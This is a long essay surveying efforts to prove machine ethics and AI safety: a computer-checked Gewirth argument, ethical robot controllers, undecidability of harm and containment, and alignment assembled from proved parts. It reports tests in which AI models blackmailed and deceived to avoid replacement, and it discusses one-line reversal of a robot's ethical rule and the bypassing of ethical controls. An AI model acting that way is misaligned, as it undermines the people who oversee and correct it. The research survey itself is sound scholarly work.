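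In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) used Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. Its standard language has no words for "ought", "possibly" or "I", so they defined them inside it. For "ought" they used a logic of conditional obligations, in which one thing ought to be so given another. This logic avoids the paradoxes that simpler logics produce when a duty arises only after someone has broken an earlier one. For "I" they used David Kaplan's logic of words whose reference depends on the speaker. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been elsewhere. They give Gewirth's claims this kind of necessity, which is weaker than truth in all possible circumstances.

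The proof didn't go through with Gewirth's stated premises alone. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the following four.

| Added premise | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Agency is essential | Whatever is an agent is one by its nature, from every point of view. |
| Seeking the good | Anything possible ought to come about, on condition that it is good for someone by definition. |
| "Ought" implies "ought to be able to" | If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible. |
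| Interference | Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it cannot come about. |

An ordinary laptop verifies the whole proof in under a second. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used a program called Nitpick, which found a situation with one individual and two possible worlds in which all the premises are true. The premises are therefore consistent, as any such proof requires. But the situation contains nobody else to harm, so it doesn't test whether the rights of different agents are compatible.

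Some of the premises have strange consequences. For example, the premise about interference is an "if and only if" claim, so if an earthquake makes someone's well-being impossible, somebody must have interfered.

"Seeking the good" causes a bigger problem, which shows up in the published proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*. The proof assumes that I act on a purpose and derives that the purpose is good for me, but the later steps use neither line and rely on "seeking the good" instead. In this logic, nothing can be obligatory on a condition that never holds. "Seeking the good" asserts a conditional obligation for everything possible, so its condition must hold for everything possible. It seems to follow that every possible state of affairs is good for everybody. That includes lacking freedom and well-being as well as having them, and the remaining steps would make the lack obligatory too.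 The consistency check doesn't detect this because the logic allows conflicting obligations.

This looks like a fault in one encoding, not in Gewirth's reasoning. Asserting the obligation only for things that are good by definition would probably repair it, and the proof would then have to use the assumption about agency. Until the encoding is fixed, the check gives Gewirth less support than the word "verified" suggests.

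Even a repaired proof would show only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they don't aim to defend Gewirth, and they call their work a first step towards assessing Kornai's claim. A computer can make the deduction extremely reliable, but it can't do the same for a premise such as "ought implies ought to be able to", which nobody is sure of to one part in 10^64. The theorem also doesn't describe any program, so it guarantees nothing about a particular AGI.

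### From needing something to having a right to it

Critics see a gap between steps 4 and 5. I may need my freedom for everything I do, and fight anyone who threatens it, without thinking that my attackers are doing anything wrong. Similarly, a chess player must protect her king if she wants to win, but her opponent has no duty to leave it alone. Brown, in *Alan Gewirth*, lists this among the main points of dispute, along with whether an agent could do without moral language.

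*Gewirth's Argument* (Pomona College, 2021) sets out Gewirth's defence, which is a proof by contradiction. Suppose I deny that others ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone. Then others may take them away, so it is permissible for me not to have them. But I have already accepted that I must have them. These claims contradict each other only if "must" and "may" belong to the same set of rules. A chess player, for example, does not contradict herself when she says that she must keep her king safe and that her opponent may attack it.

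According to Beyleveld, critics such as Nielsen are wrong to accuse Gewirth of confusing "must" with "ought". Gewirth gets the "ought" from the principle that anyone who wants an end ought to pursue the necessary means or give up the end. I can give up chess, but I can't give up every end that requires freedom and well-being and still be an agent, so I ought to defend both.

That is a good answer to the charge of confusion, but it establishes only what I ought to do. To show that other people have duties too, Beyleveld argues that an agent must oppose interference and so must regard others as bound not to interfere. But the chess player is opposed to losing her king, and that doesn't bind her opponent. Beyleveld also holds that the argument can skip rights at this stage and universalise "I ought to defend my freedom and well-being" directly, in which case it depends entirely on the universalising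 step.

The computer check doesn't help resolve this dispute, because its "ought" isn't tied to any particular agent. A duty for others not to interfere follows from "my freedom ought to be preserved" with little further argument. A critic who thinks the agent is entitled only to "I ought to preserve my freedom" would reject the premise that introduced the wider "ought".

### Shared duties or rival claims

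Two castaways have one life jacket, and each needs it to live. Each can see that the other has exactly the same reason to want it, and they may still fight over it. If Gewirth's argument shows only that each agent must defend its own interests, it establishes competing claims but no duty to anyone else.

Under what Beyleveld calls distributive universality, Agnes must defend her own conditions of action and Brian must defend his. The Principle of Generic Consistency requires collective universality, under which Agnes must also accept Brian's claim. Beyleveld lists this as a separate condition on which the argument depends, and he defends it by appeal to the ground of Agnes's claim. If she must hold that being an agent is enough to give others duties towards her, she has accepted a general rule that also covers Brian.

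An egoist can answer that Agnes cares about this agent only because it is her, and Brian isn't her. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) replies that prudent agents claim the goods that agents in general need, not just those that serve their current projects, so they have to identify with the role of a "generic agent". Because they claim rights in that role, they must grant the same rights to everyone else who fills it.

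The reply works less well for a machine with one permanent goal than for human beings, who don't know what they will want in ten years and have good reason to value all-purpose means. A machine whose only goal will ever be to prove theorems can work out what it needs for that and has little reason to think of itself as an agent in general.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's 2018 theorem is universal in the distributive sense, and their 2019 theorem in the collective sense. They write that the move from "I" to everybody rests on logic alone. That is true given their premises, but in those premises "seeking the good" already covers what is good for any individual, from anyone's point of view. An egoist would accept those premises only if "the good" meant his own good, so he would reject the argument well before the final step.

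### Machines that can restart, and the people they must recognise

Kornai and colleagues point out that the sanctity of life makes little sense as a value in a community whose members can be rebooted with little or no loss. They use this as an argument against alignment, because it suggests that human morality would guide such beings poorly. It is also a problem for Gewirth's argument. If a copy can finish my work, my purpose can succeed without my survival, so it no longer follows at step 3 that I must value my own life. Kornai had already noted in 2014 that a loose coalition of AGIs might deny that there is a single "I" to whom the argument applies.

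Beyleveld's version can answer part of this objection. He keeps the conditions of agency abstract because what meets them differs from one agent to another. People need air of a certain composition, but an agent with a different biology might not, and peanuts nourish one person but threaten another's life. A machine could therefore need electricity and intact memory where people need food and sleep, and both would have the same right to the conditions of their agency. A rebootable machine would only have to know the fact that people can't be rebooted, and wouldn't need a further value. The reply still requires the machine to need something for itself, because otherwise the machine has no claim to universalise. The plan to give a hybrid system pain might supply such a need, but the need would then come from a designer's choice and not from rationality.

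Which machines count as agents is also unclear. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because the systems work within objectives that people have programmed. Kornai requires much less. A machine meets his condition for free choice if its computation is nondeterministic in the standard technical sense, meaning that its program leaves open which of several steps comes next.

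*Precautionary reasoning and AI survival strategies* takes a middle position, drawing on tests by the AI company Anthropic in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail and deception when they faced replacement or a threat to their goals. The paper treats this behaviour as evidence of "ostensible agency". If that reading is right, the behaviour that best supports applying Gewirth's argument to these systems also violates the argument's conclusion.

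The machine also has to recognise that people are agents. People have often denied rights to their opponents by declaring them subhuman, and Kornai asks what would stop an AGI from doing the same to humanity. He suggests building the ability to recognise agents so deeply into the system that it can't be removed, or proving that every agent ought to equip itself with that ability. He thinks humanity should also treat its own members better, since a higher intelligence may not look favourably on a species that lets famines recur. Agnes can't be certain that anyone else is an agent, so Beyleveld recommends that, as a precaution, she treat those who behave like agents as agents.

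In the computer-checked version, the premise that agency is essential implies that anyone who is an agent from their own point of view is also an agent from everyone else's. A real machine would still have to pick out a person in a camera image, and the premises provide no way to do that.

### Seeing the contradiction and doing it anyway

People often recognise that they are being inconsistent and carry on. Kornai's example is the thought "I know I shouldn't, but", which he says we confront or suppress "at every slice of cheesecake". The 2023 paper calls this conflict between short-term and long-term effects the "cheesecake problem" and lists it among the hard cases that any safe AGI should be able to reason about. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the general point that someone willing to be called irrational can "skip away happily" with his old belief.

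The comparison with squaring the circle fails here because anyone can violate the Principle of Generic Consistency, whereas nobody can square the circle, even if they have never heard of the proof. The theorem implies only that an agent who violates the principle has inconsistent commitments. It rules out a consistent agent that rejects the principle, but an inconsistent one can still do harm, since holding inconsistent data doesn't stop a computer from working.

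Kornai has several answers to this. One is that contradicting itself seriously harms an agent. He cites Kierkegaard and Sartre, who thought that refusing to be oneself leads to despair. But he admits that self-deception is common among people, and he thinks it very unlikely that anyone can build AGIs that are never conflicted.

Another answer relies on competition. More rational AGIs, which respect the principle, would restrain those that don't. This works only if the more rational AGIs are also more powerful, which Kornai hopes to establish with a further theorem. It would show that no system of logic can prove more than the system used for Gewirth's argument unless it also proves Gewirth's conclusion. An AGI that rejected the principle would then have to reason with a weaker logic and would fall behind. Kornai hasn't proved this theorem and calls his remarks on it speculative. Even if someone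 proved it, an AGI could use the stronger logic, derive Gewirth's conclusion, and not act on it.

Kornai and colleagues face the same problem in their hybrid design, where they must decide whether the prover overrides the learned drives or the drives override the prover. They name this problem after David Hume, who wrote that reason is and ought to be the slave of the passions. In people, the drives sometimes override reason, which is why nobody can commit suicide by holding their breath. The researchers consider the question open and want to test different arrangements in the sandbox.

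A designer could let the prover veto any action that it can show to violate the principle. That might be a useful safeguard, but the protection would come from how the components are connected. If the learned part could run without the veto, the veto would be an external safety measure. The prover would also need reliable information about which actions harm people, so the environment model would remain just as important.

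### Whether intelligence and goals can vary independently

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so an agent could understand Gewirth's proof and still pursue a harmful goal. Kornai says our experience of ourselves largely supports the thesis, since people are free to choose their goals. But he adds that intelligence and goals are unlikely to be wholly unrelated, and cites a negative correlation between intelligence and crime. He thinks Gewirth's argument, if free of error, will "trump" the thesis for every AGI that can understand the argument.

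The correlation is weak evidence about machines because it comes from a single species, whose members grow up under laws and among people who punish crime. It also doesn't conflict with the thesis, which is about what combinations are possible. An AGI with a harmful goal would be dangerous even if most intelligent systems were kind.

Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro have argued that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same means, because those means help with almost everything. Kornai points out that Gewirth's freedom and well-being are among them. Both arguments begin with an agent that needs certain things whatever its goals are. Gewirth's agent concludes that it and others have a right to these things, while the agent that worries AI researchers concludes that it should secure them, if necessary at other people's expense. Nothing in the first three steps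 favours Gewirth's conclusion, so the dispute depends mostly on the objections to steps 5 and 7.

Both positions can be true if Gewirth's rational agent acts on its commitments, while Bostrom's thesis concerns a highly capable planner that may ignore them. Kornai himself says it is "not entirely clear" that an AGI needs the capacity to reason in Gewirth's sense. The distinction between these two kinds of agent also weakens the claim that rationality can only increase. Competition rewards systems that accomplish tasks, but no one has shown that it rewards those that keep their moral commitments consistent.

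The orthogonality thesis doesn't refute Gewirth's argument. If the argument were sound, the thesis would be false of any AGI that had to act on everything it could prove. But we lack a reason to expect AGIs to have to act on everything they can prove.

### Harm as a "structural contradiction"

A self-published blog post, *The Non-Harm Invariant* (2025), makes a similar claim without the steps about needs and rights. It defines an agent as something that keeps its identity over time and is the author of its own future, and harm as the "non-consensual collapse of another agent's option-space". It argues that an agent that can reflect on itself must apply the criteria for agency to everyone who meets them. If it destroys another agent's options, it undermines the category it belongs to, which the post calls a "structural contradiction". The post concludes that no reflective intelligence could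 keep harming agents and remain coherent, even while rewriting itself.

Like Gewirth, the post moves from what makes me an agent to how I must treat every other agent. Gewirth at least tries to show why an agent has to take this universalising step, by arguing that it claims a right on the ground of its agency. The post moves straight from recognising another agent to not harming it. A slave owner can know that his slaves have plans of their own and thwart them without losing his own agency.

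The post also treats an attempt to destroy someone's agency as an attempt to stop being an agent. Harmful choices then don't count as exercises of agency, so the claim that agents do no harm is true largely by definition. The post offers no formal proof and describes no program. It says actions against agency "cannot execute" but gives no mechanism that would stop them.

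## Robots with an ethical rule in their control system

Some roboticists start from a working machine instead of an argument about agency. They put a simple ethical rule in a robot's control system and see what the robot does. A few have then proved that the rule leads to the choices they intended. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had given real robots even limited moral principles, and one was Winfield's own.

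### A robot that simulates before it acts

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings. The simulator predicts the result of each available action for the robot and anyone nearby, and another component scores the danger. In their example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall into the hole.

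| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action with the least danger to the human. Here the robot goes ahead right and bumps into the human before they reach the hole. Winfield and colleagues note that the rule closely matches Asimov's First Law, including the clause about inaction, but they don't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

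In the experiments, a second robot played the human. It drove straight at a "hole" that existed only in software, which it couldn't detect. It did swerve to avoid collisions, so the ethical robot could save it by getting in its way. Every half second, the simulator tested about 30 possible moves, projecting each one ten seconds ahead. The working version used weighted scores instead of the if-then rule. One score favoured moves towards the robot's own goal, and a stronger one favoured moves towards anyone in danger.

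The robot rescued the "human" in every run when only one was in danger. Winfield and colleagues then added a second "human" at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post that, in 33 runs with two, the robot rescued one in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

The robot had enough time to rescue one of the two people. But they were in almost equal danger, and the simulator started afresh every half second without remembering the previous choice. The robot would set off towards one, turn towards the other, and arrive too late for both. It did better when small differences in starting time or position made one danger appear first. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should make that choice. Even a rule to finish any rescue already started would probably have prevented many of the failures.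 The robot had succeeded every time with one person, so those trials did not reveal the problem.

The robot also relied on an overhead camera system that tracked everyone's position, a simulator running on a laptop, and a map supplied by the programmers. The simulator assumed that the "human" would keep moving in a straight line. This was nearly true in this arena, but people often change direction.

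### What model checking proved

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) turned from trials to model checking. A model checker is a program that searches every state a finite system can reach for violations of a specification. A physical arena has infinitely many possible positions, so they rewrote the ethical rule as a new program and replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

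The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't confirm that the humans never fell into the hole, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and a human. Dennis and colleagues therefore proved that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in. A "belief" here is a statement stored in the program.

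This holds for both humans, but a separate calculation showed that the first never fell, while the second fell about 72% of the time. The robot always began by moving to the same far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which put the hole between it and the second human. The theorem doesn't cover people whom the robot has no safe way to reach, even when the robot's own earlier move put them out of reach.

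Dennis and colleagues also checked the rule without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions and covered all 65,536 ways of assigning predicted outcomes to them. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes, which were the human falling in the hole, the robot falling in the hole, the human having a collision, and the robot having a collision. In every case, the rule selected an action that would make the human fall only if all the other actions would too.

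This environment model (E in the schema S, E ⊢ W) is very wide because it allows any prediction. The proof is possible because the property concerns only how the program chooses among predictions. It would still hold if every prediction were wrong and the human fell every time. In workshop slides, Fisher makes the general point that verifying the part of a system that decides shows what the system tries to do, not what it does.

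Dennis and colleagues list further limits. The simulator evaluates one action at a time, so the robot may move into a position from which every next step is bad. The rule also treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances. And because the rule always gives humans priority, the robot can't come slightly too close to someone, even to avoid being destroyed.

### Ranking several principles

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed a decision-making program for unmanned aircraft that ranks ethical principles by how bad it is to violate them. Normally the aircraft follows plans that its designers have already checked against the rules of the air. If those plans run out or fail, a separate planner proposes new ones and labels each with the principles it might violate. The program picks the plan whose worst violation is least serious, and uses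 the number of violations to break ties.

In one example, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right.

| Plan | What it puts at risk (4 is the worst rank) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | A manned aircraft (4) |

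The program turns left. In later work on the same approach, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues formally verified that the program chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs" (*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, 2016).

Because of that qualification, the theorem remains true even if the program turns the aircraft towards a person. If the planner fails to notice the staff member, turning right seems to risk only the aircraft, which is better than risking the aircraft and the lights, so the program turns right.

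The ranking also depends only on whether a plan might violate a principle, not on how likely or serious the violation would be. If something blocked the way to the left, the program would turn towards the staff member to avoid even a remote chance of hitting the manned aircraft. This is again the problem of specifying tolerable risk. The proof shows only that the program follows the ranking, and does not establish that following it is desirable.

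### Acting only with proof of permission

Dennis and colleagues prove properties of the decision-maker before it is used. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) also want proofs while the robot is working, so that it may perform an action only if there is a proof that the action is permissible.

People first choose an ethical code, which may mix theories, for example using one for painkiller doses and another for mercy killing. Logicians translate it into a deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission. They add general truths, such as how time is ordered, and local facts, such as the hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover then looks for the required proof. If it can't settle the matter, the robot stops and human overseers decide.

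Bringsjord and colleagues give an example with two robots in an intensive care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support so that her organs can save five other people. The other could delay a patient's expensive pain medication to save the hospital money. They write four candidate codes and test whether each implies the best outcome, in which the first patient stays on life support and the second gets his medication. Only the code that requires both implies that outcome.

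The conclusion is therefore close to the premises. The example also assumes that the robots fulfil their strict obligations, which is a large part of what one would have to prove to give a guarantee for a real robot.

Bringsjord and colleagues discuss three difficulties. One is that people sometimes break the rules, and the robot then has to reason about a situation that should never have arisen. They illustrate this with a puzzle from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Jones ought to perform life-saving surgery. If he does, he ought to tell the patient beforehand that he will, and if he doesn't, he ought not to tell the patient that. He doesn't perform the surgery. In standard deontic logic, it follows both that he ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to, which that logic treats as a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies anything, a robot using that logic could "prove"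 that any action was permissible. Bringsjord and colleagues were working on logics that avoid this.

Another difficulty is that more expressive logics make proofs slower to find. Bringsjord and colleagues expected a robot to need no more than four million formulas, which they thought theorem provers could already handle fast enough. The method also needs an ethical code that people can state clearly. Where nobody can write one, Bringsjord and colleagues recommend not using robots for life-or-death work.

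Stopping to consult people is a sensible default but isn't always safe. A patient in intensive care may die while the robot waits for an answer. Bringsjord and colleagues also want robots to perform every obligatory action, except when those actions conflict, and a robot that has stopped may not be doing that.

### One changed line of code

A proof about a rule also doesn't prevent someone from changing it. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how easily someone could reverse a robot's ethical rule. They used two humanoid robots. One stood in for a human who had to choose between two buttons, and the other had information about which button was correct. This second robot could go to either button, point at either, or do nothing, and it used a simulator to predict the result of each action. The robot standing in for the human always accepted its advice.

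The simulator's predictions gave a score for the human and a score for the robot. A single line of code combined them into the value that the robot tried to maximise.

| Version | Value the robot maximises | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Pointed out the correct button when the human headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the human did |
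| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the correct one |

Nothing else in the program changed. To protect people from a loss, the robot has to predict what would cause it, and the robot can use the same predictions to cause the loss.

One edit here removes the ethics and leaves the rest of the machine intact, whereas removing the First Law in *The Caves of Steel* would take fifty years. This is strong evidence against treating "built in" as "permanent". The 2014 robot's rule was just as easy to remove, because its simulator ran alongside an ordinary controller that could work without it. By the test used for built-in safety, both rules are external safety measures, even though they are part of the robots' control systems.

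Vanderelst and Winfield go further and claim that the intelligence an ethical robot needs can always serve an unethical one. Three experiments on a single design can't establish that this is always true. The work needed for the reversal depends on the design, and it might be much greater if the ethical rule were spread throughout the control system instead of confined to one line. But the rule would then be harder to verify, and Dennis and colleagues separated it from the rest of the system precisely so that they could verify it easily.

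Rerunning a model checker on the altered program could expose the change, but someone would have to rerun it and have the power to stop the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield consider a related safeguard in which a secure server must confirm a robot's ethical rules, and the robot stops working if the check fails. They doubt this would deter determined designers or hackers and conclude that preventing misuse requires law and regulation.

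### Putting ethics in the operating system

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, look for an engineering solution. They imagine terrorists who steal a military robot and delete its excellent ethical controls. They compare such controls to the speed limiters in many cars, which owners can disable by following instructions from the internet, leaving the car working perfectly well.

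Their solution is an "ethical substrate", a layer of the operating system between the robot's higher-level software and its sensors and motors. Every planned action and every new or altered piece of software would have to pass through this layer.

The layer would also catch problems that no single component reveals. In one example, one module requires a care robot to meet its patient's needs. Another records that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any. The robot's background knowledge includes that it could get money by selling drugs and that this is illegal, and its designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each module passes a check on its own, but together they would lead the robot to sell drugs. A theorem prover found the contradiction when it examined all the information at once.

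Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had not built the full system. Their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of medical or military robots. Its existing software reasoned about ethics only when the robot's main system called it, which they acknowledge fails their own requirement. They also want the substrate to be formally verified, but say very few people are trained to do this.

Moving the controls to a lower level would make them harder to remove, because no one could bypass them by changing only the higher-level software. But it wouldn't make removal impossible, since a well-funded thief who has the hardware could try to install a different operating system.

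### Why the method doesn't carry over to large learned models

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) extends these methods by using fuzzy logic for ethical decisions based on risk. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to a degree, so risk can also have degrees, whereas the aircraft's ranking treats it as either present or absent. Besides verification, the paper covers validation, which means checking that a machine behaves as people want. One validation method it describes is an "ethical Turing test", which compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's.

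Researchers also haven't settled what to verify. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that some dilemmas have no agreed solution, and argue that asking the people affected for their values isn't enough to guarantee a correct system. They call for more systematic work on which properties an ethical machine should have.

Large learned models present a more basic obstacle. Dennis and colleagues could check their rule because they had written it themselves, with named outcomes, a severity for each outcome and a short list of actions. A large language model consists of billions of numbers that training has adjusted, with no line of code that contains an ethical rule and no labelled variable that means "a human is in danger". Its possible outputs are too numerous to list. Before a model checker could establish that the model always picks the least harmful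 option, someone would have to define the options and the harms in terms of those numbers. Existing methods can prove some properties of neural networks directly, but only much narrower ones.

An engineer could instead put a learned model inside a system that checks the model's proposed actions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's scheme allows this. A module can use a neural network, or even choose at random, as long as it comes with a logical description of its knowledge, its abilities and what it treats as obligatory or forbidden. The theorem prover uses only this description and does not examine the network. If the description leaves out something harmful that the network can do, the prover may approve the module anyway.

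## Undecidability, and systems assembled from parts proved aligned

A verifier could read a module's program instead of relying on its description, but mathematical results going back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 show that no verifier can determine, for every program, whether it will ever harm anyone. Some researchers conclude that nobody can prove an AGI safe, while others conclude that designers should build new systems from parts they have already proved safe instead of trying to check arbitrary ones.

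### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten stops at zero, and one that starts at zero and keeps adding 1 until it reaches a negative number never stops. It is often hard to tell whether a program will stop. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop if such a number exists, but mathematicians have neither found one nor proved that there are none. Running the program may not answer the question, because a search that has gone on for a year might still end tomorrow.

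The halting problem is to find one algorithm that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether the program will eventually stop on that input. Turing proved that no such algorithm exists. Suppose someone claims to have written one, called H. A programmer can then use H to write a program C that works as follows:

1. C takes the text of a program as its input.
2. It uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text.
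3. If H answers yes, C goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, C stops.

When C runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs that it will stop, and stops if H outputs that it will run forever, so H is wrong either way. The same argument rules out any other proposed algorithm, because a version of C can be built for each one.

Anyone who has H can run it on C, look at the answer, and know that C will do the opposite. The proof shows only that no single algorithm can be right about every program.

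### From halting to harm

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. No algorithm can correctly decide, for all programs, whether they have such a property. For example, no algorithm can always tell whether a program ever prints a swear word. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program is under 100 lines long, because that concerns the program's text, and an algorithm can check it by counting the lines.

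The proof hides the behaviour in question behind a computation that may never finish. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used this method in the first well-known application of undecidability to superintelligence. They suppose that someone has a perfect test, Harm(R, D), which decides whether running program R on data D will harm people. The test would then solve the halting problem:

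1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because it is pure computation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops.
4. Apply the test to HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T stops on I.

Since this would work for every T and I, and no algorithm solves the halting problem, there is no perfect test for harm.

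Alfonseca and colleagues conclude from this that nobody can compute how to contain a superintelligence. They assume that such a machine can run any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that it can do at least one harmful thing. Under their strict definition of containment, a control strategy must stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. A strategy that sometimes blocks a harmless action doesn't meet this definition, even if it protects everyone.

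The proof also contains a hint of how designers might work around undecidability. In step 3, T is harmless whatever it computes, because it has no connection to the world. The same is true of every program isolated in this way, so we can be sure that infinitely many programs are safe without examining any of them. This is complete confinement, and a machine that people want to use can't stay that isolated. But it shows that safety can follow from how a system is arranged even when its behaviour is undecidable.

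### One test for all programs, or one proof for one program

Rice's theorem rules out a single test that works for all programs, but a designer needs only one useful program and a proof about it. The theorem does not prevent the proof about the lift, because that proof relies on the structure of a single controller and does not cover other programs.

People can keep solving individual cases of a problem that is undecidable in general. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the "busy beaver", the simple machine with n internal states that writes the most symbols before it stops. No algorithm can identify it for every n. When they wrote, the five-state case was still unsolved because nobody had managed to show that about 40 of the machines run forever. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled that case with a computer-checked proof. Alfonseca and colleagues take the busy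 beaver as a warning, since the methods have to become more complex without limit as n grows and an AGI is far larger than any of these machines. But busy-beaver researchers have to deal with every machine of a given size, while a designer can choose one that is easy to analyze.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a verifier that is allowed to answer "don't know". The type checkers in many programming languages work this way. They reject some programs that would have run correctly, but the programs they accept are free of a whole class of errors. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives the exact limit, which still allows a rulebook to certify some safe programs.

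Alfonseca and colleagues considered and rejected restricting the class of programs. They argue that formal verification works for things like train scheduling, but that a superintelligence will be written in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any algorithm, and will take in the state of the world through powerful sensors. The point about the language is weak, because someone could write a lift controller in such a language and still verify it.

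*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* makes a stronger claim, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. This is true of any machine that runs whatever program its users supply, since no algorithm can tell for every input whether the machine will stop. Other properties of such a machine may still be provable. The operating-system kernel seL4 can run any program, yet researchers have computer-checked proofs that its code meets its specification and that, when set up correctly, it prevents programs from changing memory they have no permission to change.

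The point about sensors is much stronger, because nobody has an adequate model of the environment for a machine that deals with the whole world. But that difficulty would remain even if every question about programs were decidable.

### Building only what has a proof

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem and conclude from it that an AI system's architecture should guarantee alignment, so that nobody has to impose it afterwards on an arbitrary model.

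Melo and colleagues set aside the problem of stating what people want by assuming a judge function, J(i, o), which returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i and "false" if not. A model M is aligned if J(i, M(i)) is true for every input i. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for every M. They also show it directly with a model that runs the proposed verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, though nobody designing a safe system would have any reason to build that model.

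Their method starts with a finite list of models proved aligned and a finite list of operations that preserve alignment. Any system built from these in finitely many steps is aligned, by the same kind of induction as for the lift. There are infinitely many such systems, and the record of how each was built serves as its proof of alignment. Many other aligned systems will be missing from this collection.

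The worked example is about halting, not harm. One layer of an ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications. Stacking finitely many layers preserves this property, so the whole network also halts.

Stacking components that the judge approves individually does not guarantee that it will approve the combined result. Suppose a judge approves a dose of medicine if it is within 10 mg of the input dose. Component A adds up to 8 mg when it rounds to the nearest tablet, and component B adds up to 8 mg for body weight. Each passes for every input, but together they can add 16 mg, which the judge rejects. In symbols, approval of (i, A(i)) and of (A(i), B(A(i))) does not imply approval of (i, B(A(i))).

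The method works for some judges. If the judge requires only that a number never goes down, two components that each obey this rule also obey it together. If approval depends only on the final output, the last component can ensure it alone. So a designer needs a welfare condition with the right structure, and Melo and colleagues give no operations that preserve anything like human welfare.

*CAGE* (2026) identifies a similar problem for AI agents that act on information from other software. Suppose a lorry weighs 9 tonnes according to a scale that may be wrong by up to 0.8 tonnes. A database lists the next bridge's limit as 10 tonnes, but the entry may be for the wrong bridge, in which case the true limit is 9.2. If only the scale is wrong, the lorry weighs at most 9.8 tonnes and the bridge holds. If only the database is wrong, 9 tonnes is still under 9.2. If both are wrong, the lorry could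 weigh 9.8 tonnes and exceed the bridge's limit of 9.2. In general, with a listed limit q, a measurement error of up to ε and a possible drop of Δ in the limit, both separate checks pass but the combination fails when the measured weight is above q − Δ − ε and no higher than either q − ε or q − Δ. In this example, that is any reading above 8.4 tonnes and up to 9.2.

Combining proofs is easier when the property being proved determines how errors add up. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) combines certificates for separate stages of a system built around a large language model into one limit on how much disturbance the whole system can tolerate. The proof behind one of the certificates is sound, but it applies only when a certain inequality holds. The inequality held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries.

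Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, holds that alignment does not in general carry over from parts to wholes. He cites a study by Shen and colleagues of AI agents whose underlying models had been trained on a written set of ethical principles. Groups of these agents achieved business goals better than single agents did, but followed the principles less well. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies he cites establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies therefore show that the effects of safety training can weaken in a group, but not that Melo and colleagues' induction fails.

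### Checking every input

If a model always finishes and its input has a fixed length of L bits, a computer can run the model on each of the 2^L possible inputs and use the judge to check each output. Melo and colleagues call alignment in this case decidable but intractable.

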